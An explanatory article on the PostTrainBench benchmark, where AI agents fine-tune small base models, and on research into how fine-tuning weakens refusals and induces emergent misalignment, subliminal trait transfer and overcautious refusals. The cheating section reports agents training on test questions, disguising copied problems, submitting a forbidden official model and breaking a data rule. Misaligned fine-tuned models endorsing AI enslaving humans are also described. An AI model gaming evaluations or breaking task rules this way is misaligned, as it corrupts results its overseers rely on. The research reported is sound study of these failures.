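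An *agent* here is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, write files and search the web on its own. Each agent gets roughly the resources a hobbyist would have with a GPU rented for a day, so the benchmark is good recent evidence on quick fine-tunes of base models, even though no human does the tuning.

### What the agent has to do

Rank and colleagues give the agent a base model, one target test, an H100 and ten hours. They supply no training data, starter code or recommended settings. The four base models are Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Gemma 3 4B. There are seven tests:

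| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths |
| GSM8K | School maths |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice science questions |
| HumanEval | Completing short Python functions |
| BFCL | Function calling: turning a request into a correctly written command for a piece of software |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing, which an AI judge compares with the official Qwen3 1.7B's |
| HealthBench-Easy | Conversations about health, which an AI judge marks |

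A full evaluation pairs every base model with every test, for a total of 28 jobs that each produce a separate model. The agent may use any training method and any data except the target test's questions and answers. It may not alter the grading program, and it must submit a model it tuned from the given base.

The agent can run the grading program on its own work at any point. In one published log, an agent checked its progress on 150 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Choosing between model versions based on these checks inflates the final score a little, even if the agent never trains on the problems.

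In that log, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3 4B to program, and the model scored 0% on the first check. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove anything resembling HumanEval. Its first training run, described earlier, hit a time limit after almost six hours. With less than four hours left, it trained on 20,000 examples instead, added a missing configuration file, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model, plus the GPU rental. The official Gemma 3 4B scores 69.5% on HumanEval, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a newer agent system.

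### How the seven scores become one

Rank and colleagues first average each test over the four base models. They then weight the tests by how little the official post-training improved them:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the official models' average on test $i$, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the untuned base models' average. On AIME the official models score 29.2 and the base models 1.7, so $w$ is 1/27.5, or 0.0364. On function calling the scores are 85.0 and 1.5, so $w$ is 1/83.5, or 0.0120. The seven values of $w$ add up to 0.1606. Dividing by that total gives AIME a weight of 22.6% and function calling a weight of 7.5%, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

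Under this formula, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one test adds the same 6.2 points (1/0.1606) to the final score. The final score is therefore 7.5 (the base models' score) plus 43.6 times the average share of the gap that the agent closed.

### The first results

The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. These are its average scores over three attempts, in per cent. The last column is the share of the gap between the untuned and official models that it closed:

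| Test | Base, untuned | Base, few-shot prompt | Opus 4.6's models | Official models | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
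| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **51.1** | **36%** |

Function calling and GPQA account for 60% of the agent's total gain. The GPQA score is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among the four options for each question would get 25%.

As the third column shows, the base models with few-shot prompts and no training do as well as or better than Opus 4.6's tuned models on four of the seven tests. The agent is ahead overall only because of function calling. Without that test, and with the other weights rescaled, Opus 4.6 falls to 18.9%, few-shot prompting rises to 19.4%, and no agent in the first round beats few-shot prompting. The official models would score 48.4%.

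The AIME figures rest on very few answers. The test has 30 questions, so the four base models give 120 answers in total. They got two right before tuning. The versions tuned by Opus 4.6 averaged six, and the official models got 35.

The agents' models did surprisingly poorly on writing, losing to a small official model more than nine times out of ten. Fine-tunes of Llama made outside Meta did at least as well as Meta's release when an AI judge compared chat answers. The agents' models faced a newer opponent and a different judge, which may explain part of the difference, but some of them were clearly broken. In one log, hours of training runs ended in garbled text. Large collections of good chat answers were freely available, so a careful person would probably have done better on this test with the same GPU.

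Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were not far behind overall, scoring 21.6% and 21.4%. Scores varied by about two points between repeated attempts, so the ranking at the top means little. The agents also had different strengths. GPT-5.2's models, for example, scored 55.9% on school maths, 15 points higher than Opus 4.6's.

The scaffold mattered too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above doing nothing.

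### Why base models score below chance

The untuned base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often didn't produce an answer that the grading program could read.

The benchmark puts every question in a chat template, so an untuned model often rambles instead of choosing an option, which scores zero. A model that guessed at random and gave a readable answer only a third of the time would score about 8%.

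Rank and colleagues keep the template fixed so that agents have to improve the model and can't just write a better prompt. As a result, much of the early improvement comes from better formatting. An agent that teaches a model to always name one of the four letters can raise the model's GPQA score from 8.5% to 25% without teaching it any science. By the formula above, that closes 60% of the gap on the test and adds 3.7 points to the overall score.

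The effect is large on other tests as well. *TrainExplorer* lists the untuned scores for single base models in the chat template, and Rank and colleagues give scores for the same models with few-shot prompts in plain text. For two of the models, they compare like this:

| | In the chat template | Few-shot, plain text | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 21.1 | 52.9 | 82.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B, HumanEval | 6.1 | 32.4 | 70.1 |
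| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 6.1 | 6.0 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HumanEval | 0.6 | 0.5 | 69.5 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) recovers about half of what official post-training added to SmolLM3 in school maths, and 40% in programming. It recovers nothing for Gemma. Gemma did improve when Opus 4.5 trained it, so it didn't lack the ability. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, scored 67.7% on HumanEval with a few-shot prompt and no training, close to the official models' average.

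Rank and colleagues expected agents to raise scores from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is enough for that. Going further requires making the model better at maths or programming.

### Ten hours, mostly unused

Agents reached 10% to 12% after one hour, and scores rose with more time. Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten.

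Many agents didn't use all ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after 53 minutes on average and scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort, and stopped after 99 minutes on average and scored 17.8% at high effort. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often quit well before ten hours. Their website now has separate entries for agents that a person told to continue each time they stopped.

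Within each scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher. The extra hours may not have caused the higher scores, because a more capable agent may also be better at finding useful work to do next.

Higher reasoning effort didn't always improve scores either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort, but its score dropped from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer sessions overflowed the agent's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so it had to work from summaries of its earlier steps.

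The runs cost little. GPU rental for all 28 jobs comes to at most about $840. Fees for the agents' own models ranged from under $35 for several of OpenAI's and Moonshot's models to about $910 for Qwen3 Max. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%, slightly below the untuned base models, and many of its runs ended early without a usable model.

### Agents nearly always choose supervised fine-tuning

Every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method, and most used nothing else. Rank and colleagues read the training scripts and found reinforcement learning only in scripts from Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a round of GRPO after fine-tuning in a third of its jobs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3%. Preference tuning appeared once, when Sonnet 4.6 tried DPO for creative writing.

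The agents differed more in how they fine-tuned. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of cases, and Kimi K2.5 used QLoRA in more than half of its scripts. Agents put most of their effort into trying new data and settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per job.

The results on individual tests fit this. In Olmo 3, most of the improvement in competition maths came after instruction tuning, and competition maths is one of the tests where the agents did worst. But it's not clear that more reinforcement learning would have helped within ten hours. Sonnet 4.6 used it most and had the best HumanEval score in the first round, 42.4%. Yet it got only 25.7% on school maths, where an automatic check is just as easy to write. These scores come from a single attempt at each job, so they're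 weak evidence either way.

### Beating the official model at function calling

The agents beat official releases in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also got SmolLM3 to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official model, which its developers had trained specifically to use tools.

Function calling suits a quick fine-tune unusually well. The benchmark uses only tasks that require a single call with exactly the right name and arguments. A base model can already mostly understand the request, so it mainly has to learn to write the answer in one strict format, and thousands of public examples demonstrate this.

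The one other reported win is on GPQA, where an agent got Gemma to 33% and the official model scored 31%. The test has 448 questions, so a two-point difference could easily be luck, particularly since the 33% is the best of many attempts.

The 89% record also deserves some suspicion, because the agent that set it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, frequently trained on the test questions. The function-calling questions are on Hugging Face in a file labelled as training data, and Rank and colleagues caught the agent training on them with three of the four base models. They replace the scores of runs that fail their check for this, so the record presumably comes from a run that passed.

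Even a clean win of this kind doesn't make the agent's model a rival to the official one. Google's Gemma has to call functions, write stories, solve maths problems, speak many languages and refuse dangerous requests, all with one set of weights, while the agent's version only has to call functions. Nobody tested its other abilities, and it may have lost many of them, as the customer-support model described earlier did.

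The overall average has the same problem. No single model scored 23.2%, which is an average over 28 specialized models, each tested only on its own subject. The 51.1% comes from four general models that were each tested on all seven subjects. The official models also used thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten for the agents. Rank and colleagues note on the benchmark's website that the two results are not directly comparable. An agent that had to produce one model for all seven tests would almost certainly score lower.

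### Cheating, and how the benchmark scores it

Some agents trained on the test. The crudest method was to download the test questions and use them as training data, in one case ten times over. Others copied test problems into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples, or renamed functions to make the copies harder to spot. A few looked at which questions their model had failed, then wrote training examples aimed at those questions.

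After several failed attempts to tune Qwen3 1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official instruct model instead and said so in a comment in its script.

To catch such cases, another AI agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and looks for test data in the training set and for forbidden models. If it finds either, the run gets the untuned base model's score. In one batch of newly tested agents, the checking agent flagged 23 runs by five agents for using test data. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, out of its 84 runs, and eight of the 12 were on HumanEval. Its winning score of 23.2% already includes the penalty for those runs.

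Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations or flag innocent runs. Its instructions also don't mention a separate rule against using OpenAI's paid service to write training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule two and a half hours into a job, spent several more hours on failed training runs, and then broke the rule. Rank and colleagues think it had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

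They also see a correlation between ability and rule-breaking because the best agent broke the rules most often, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 cheated and still scored only around 10%. Opus 4.6 does seem to have been better at disguising what it did.

### From 23% to the forties

Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in early 2026. Opus 4.7 took first place on the leaderboard in April 2026. In the version of the paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, Rank and colleagues report 27.9% for the best agent, still below the official models' 51.1%.

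Version 1.2 of the benchmark, from September 2026, drops function calling and changes the scoring. Its leading agents score about 41% to 44%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the official models' 51.1%, which comes from version 1. Without function calling, the official models' score falls to 48.4%, as calculated above, and the other scoring changes could raise or lower it. The current gap can't be stated reliably without an official score under the new rules. The agents have very likely closed a good part of it, since dropping function calling, their best test, should have lowered their scores.

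The gains may come partly from stronger teacher models rather than greater skill at post-training. The official versions of these four models date from 2025, so their developers could use only the teacher models available then. The rules forbid an agent to submit or fine-tune another model, but let it download and run one. An agent in the autumn of 2026 can therefore use a much stronger teacher, or a dataset written by one. Rank and colleagues had predicted that approaching the official scores would probably take distillation from better models, reinforcement learning or some new method.

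It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better teachers, because the detailed analysis of training scripts covers the agents of early 2026, which mostly relied on existing public datasets. The answer matters little to someone who just wants a good small model, since they can use the same teachers today. It matters more for the claim that agents are catching up with expert teams, because those teams could also do better if they repeated the work now.

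Researchers are also building systems specifically for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that improved PostTrainBench results by adding structure around the agent. One keeps a tree of the datasets it has tried and a record of the lessons from each. Another splits the work into fixed steps for planning, preparing data, training and testing. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training practice tasks and fine-tunes the agent on records of good attempts.

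These systems address a weakness that Lim and colleagues found in a study cited by *RSI-Prime* (2026), a follow-up to RSI-Dojo. Agents in the study could repeatedly fix broken code and rerun training, but they rarely changed their original strategy when the results were bad.

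## How safe is a quickly tuned chat model?

None of PostTrainBench's seven tests checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so an agent could top the leaderboard with a model that assists anyone who asks for help committing fraud.

The safety of a quickly tuned chat model depends on which model was tuned. A base model has had no safety training, so its caution has to come from the tuning data. An official instruct model already refuses many harmful requests, but further tuning can make it refuse fewer of them, even when the new data is harmless.

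### Base models tuned only to be helpful

If every example in a dataset pairs a request with a useful answer, training on it makes a useful answer more likely after any request, including a request for help with a burglary. The base model's pretraining data contains many refusals, but this tuning doesn't train the model to produce them.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca's data. They read its answers to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 of the answers unsafe. The model would reject a prejudiced claim when asked for its opinion, but argue for the same claim when told to write a justification.

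Some datasets contain a bit of caution by accident. Vicuna's training conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they included ChatGPT's refusals, and Vicuna won't explain how to kill someone. Its developers got this caution without extra work, but they had no control over which requests the refusals covered.

Bianchi and colleagues also tried to make the model more cautious. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote these as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals. Adding 100 of these examples to the 20,000 made the model less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made it much less so. The general quality of its answers didn't drop. On part of AlpacaEval, the model won 30% of its comparisons with no safety examples, 34% with 500 and 33% with 2,000, and these differences are within the noise.

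Models trained on safety examples worded as questions, such as how to break into a house, complied more often when the same kind of request came as an instruction to write a guide.

Too many safety examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000 of them, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, including questions about where to shoot a photo. It had apparently learned to react to alarming words. Bianchi and colleagues added only unsafe requests, so none of their examples used such words harmlessly.

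Olmo 3 provides newer evidence, because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7B checkpoints unsafe requests from two benchmarks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers. These are the shares of unsafe answers, in per cent:

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
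|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, finished | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The base model's 39% probably makes it look more cautious than it is, because base models often ramble, and an answer counts as unsafe only if it gives real help.

The best result came right after instruction tuning, before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning. So a quick fine-tune can in principle refuse most direct requests for harm, as long as its data covers them. Safety examples made up roughly 5% of Olmo's instruction data, which anyone can download.

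The same study tested versions of Olmo that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, well above the base model's rate. But the rate was 35.1% for the version trained on maths and only 10.3% for the one trained to follow precise instructions, so skipping safety data doesn't always make a model less safe than its base.

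Reasoning seems to add some risk. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking switched off and on. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes, by 2 to 9 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance.

### Official models tuned on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, drew attention to the second case. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on ordinary instruction datasets, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama. They then made 330 harmful requests across 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score:

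| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, questions about images | 0 | 18.8 |

A company that tuned Llama 2 this way would have undone much of Meta's safety work without noticing, because the model still behaved well on ordinary requests. The damage was consistently worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

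In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, training five copies of each on Dolly and on Alpaca. Harmful answers increased substantially in every case, though the size of the increase varied with the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the unsafe requests and another with 82%. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions on Hugging Face. If the researchers used the base versions, the result is weaker evidence about official releases.

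Larger models also show the effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tuned official Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on Dolly for one epoch at a fairly high learning rate. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose substantially, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5 32B.

The most thorough recent replication is less alarming. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four official models with LoRA and kept the version that was most accurate on the task, as a real developer would. They asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions, and Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful text, judged the answers. These are the percentages it marked as harmful:

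| Tuned on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Except in the multiple-choice row, both 8B models ended up about as safe as they started, and Qwen3 4B got safer. Safety usually fell in the first epoch or two and then recovered. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why it recovered.

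The two very high numbers in the multiple-choice row are mostly a measurement error. Those models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes, and Llama Guard marked many of these letters as harmful. The low score for Qwen3 4B on true-or-false questions might make the model look safer than it is, since a model that only says "True" can't give harmful instructions.

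The choice of test questions can also determine whether a tuned model looks safer or less safe than the original. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tuned the same model on the same maths problems and reported a substantial loss of safety.

The learning rate probably explains some of the disagreement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tuned three official models on seven tasks at two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate damaged safety much more on most tasks, but it usually gave better accuracy. A developer who picks the learning rate by accuracy alone will therefore tend to pick the less safe model. An older Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the three, lost a lot of safety even at the low rate.

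Released fine-tunes also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14 were safer, and the average difference was small enough to be chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their Llama counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe than theirs.

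### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls *shallow safety alignment*. In that study, making a base model more likely to open with a simple refusal was enough to bring its safety close to that of an official chat model. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 and its chat version differ mostly near the start of an answer.

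A small shift at the start can then change the whole response. Suppose the model opens by either refusing or starting to help, and the refusal's score is higher by $g$. The chance of a refusal is then $\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns reward scores into probabilities. With an invented gap of 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Alpaca has thousands of examples in which the assistant answers immediately, and training on them lowers the gap. If the gap falls to 1, the model refuses 73% of the time, and at −1 only 27%. If safety training had also affected later tokens, the model would have more chances to stop after starting to help.

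*DataShield* (2026) found that tuning on harmless data makes a model more compliant in general but doesn't damage its ability to recognise harmful requests. This suggests that the tuned model still has the information it needs to refuse, but uses it less.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the loss of safety comes from the content of the examples or just from the process of training. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. The model lost far less safety than it did with the original answers, and after one epoch on Dolly it was slightly safer than before training. So most of the loss comes from new content, and running LoRA on thousands of examples has little effect on safety by itself.

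This is partly because training changes the weights most when the model predicts tokens badly, and a model's own answers contain few such tokens. Training on these answers therefore barely changes the weights, but it also teaches the model very little.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known safety problem in fine-tuned models is that they refuse too rarely, which is fairly easy to test for. A dataset with a hidden flaw can cause stranger behaviour.

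Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that each contained a security hole and didn't mention it. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But on eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile or harmful in ways nobody had asked for, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. For GPT-4.1 tuned the same way, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

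Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They ran three control experiments to find the cause:

- Training on secure code didn't produce it.
- Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either, if the user in each example had asked for security holes, say for a class.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't become hostile in general.

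The second control is the most interesting because the code is identical and only the request differs. The researchers suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users would probably behave badly in other ways too.

The models trained on insecure code typically continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so a developer who only tests refusals could miss the problem.

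The 20% figure overstates how often this happens, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Insecure code is unusual training data, but bad advice has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. In every field, the wrong answers produced more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are also more likely to pass a quick check. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice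 raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the official instruct model did after the same training. They had to place each question inside the code of a small web app because the tuned base model answered everything with code.

Smaller models seem much less likely to become misaligned, at least when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion weights, twice each, on insecure and on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B became more misaligned on the insecure code both times, and three others did so once. Most quick fine-tunes use models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3 235B, but other data can make smaller models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful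 medical data made Qwen3 32B misaligned about 42% of the time, and the 8B version up to 9%.

### Can a developer stop training in time?

The two teams disagree about whether stopping early prevents emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that checkpoint had learned 93% of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came after 8 of 40 steps. They conclude that training for too long causes the misalignment.

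Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would solve the misalignment they saw in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct. In their runs, the model began to learn the task before its misalignment became detectable, but its skill and misalignment then both kept growing.

Early stopping probably reduces the problem, but finding the right moment is hard. Schreiber and Goldstein needed a second model trained on clean data for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know the data has a flaw won't have one. A checkpoint that shows no statistically significant difference may still be slightly misaligned. With medical data, early stopping avoided untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

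OpenAI's service doesn't give access to GPT-4o checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the model's learning rate to 3% of its normal value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Other remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with other data in various proportions. The models gave more misaligned answers when a question came with a coding template that resembled the training examples. A model for programmers could therefore pass a test of everyday questions and still misbehave when used for coding.

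### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering the training text doesn't always help, because a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues (2026) call this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the basic experiment, a teacher model is given a system prompt describing it as obsessed with an animal, such as cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trains on these sequences, which never mention animals. When the student is later prompted for its favourite animal, it sometimes outputs "cats".

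The researchers repeated this with a misaligned teacher, a GPT-4.1 model they had tuned on Betley's insecure code. They removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the murder section of California's penal code). Training on the remaining sequences could still make the student misaligned.

This matters for quick fine-tunes because many of them rely on distillation. The effect appears when the teacher and student share a starting model. Magpie comes close to this, since it tuned the Llama 3 base model on text from Llama 3 Instruct. There is no sign that anything bad passed to the tuned model, but reading the conversations wouldn't show whether it had.

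It is unclear how widespread the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that it appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper argues that LoRA causes the effect, at least in the open-weight models it examines. If so, the effect would be less of a concern for companies that train all the weights, but it would still matter for most quick fine-tunes, which use LoRA.

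### Unfamiliar facts

Many people tune a model to teach it new facts, such as details about their company's products. This works poorly and can make the model less truthful about everything else.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained models to answer factual questions without looking anything up, and varied the share of examples whose answers the models didn't already know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than the familiar ones. As they learned them, their false answers about facts they had known before increased linearly with the number of new facts learned.

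A likely reason is that such examples show an assistant confidently stating something the model has no basis for, so the model learns to make unfounded claims along with the new facts. The model may also insert a new product name where it doesn't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

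This is probably part of the reason why the ChatGPT imitations described earlier made so many factual errors.

The model learns unfamiliar facts last, so stopping after an epoch or two limits the harm. For company information, it is usually better to have software look up the relevant document and put it in the prompt.

### Safer training

Mixing in safety data is the simplest defence, but it is less effective at preserving an official model's safety than Bianchi's results might suggest. Qi and colleagues added safety examples when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca:

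| Safety examples | Worst-score answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |
| Original model, before tuning | 5.5% |

The best mixture undid less than half of the damage. Several hundred written refusals didn't replace the reinforcement learning OpenAI had used to make the original model safe.

Choosing the right safety examples helps a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples gave inconsistent results and sometimes made a model less safe. Their method picks the requests where the model's response is furthest from a proper refusal, as measured by the model's internal activations. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they added safety examples equal to 1% of the training data. Across seven tasks, harmful requests succeeded on average 59.2% of the time with random examples and 13.7% with selected ones.

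A cruder version needs no special software. Zhang and colleagues gave each of three models a set of harmful requests and separated the ones it refused from the ones it answered. Training on refusals to the requests the model had answered worked better for all three.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better training settings cut harmful answers from 16% to under 5% for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper also proposes keeping a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out sudden changes. Together with the stable results for the 8B models above, this reduction is good evidence that harmless tuning doesn't have to make a model unsafe.

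Some methods restrict how the weights can change. SafeLoRA treats the chat vector (the official instruct weights minus the base weights) as the direction of the safety training. If LoRA's change points too far away from this direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Maths accuracy | Harmful | Science accuracy | Harmful |
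|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |

On maths, SafeLoRA halved the harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On science, even its most accurate version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful answers. SafeLoRA is worth trying, but a developer can't assume that it worked.

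Another approach is to protect the first tokens of the response. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes a form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to their original values while letting the rest of the answer change freely. This follows from the idea that safety training is shallow, though the paper notes that such methods often require manual adjustment.

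Latif and colleagues tried to restore safety in a small reasoning model called VibeThinker-3B. They rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, which should discourage it from refusing everything. After training on only 30 prompts, the model gave fewer unsafe responses and kept most of its maths ability. The same Claude model judged the responses in both training and the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect how Claude scores them.

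### Testing and filters

Since the effect of tuning is so hard to predict, developers should test the model before and after, with the same questions, template and sampling settings. The number of questions matters. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 5%, a 50-question test can easily be off by 6 percentage points, and a 440-question test by 2. These margins don't include the differences between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

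The test should include harmless requests with alarming words, to catch excessive refusals, and open-ended questions, to catch emergent misalignment. Some of the prompts should resemble those the model will receive in actual use, with the same system prompt and format. A person also has to read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge may mistake a stray letter for a dangerous reply.

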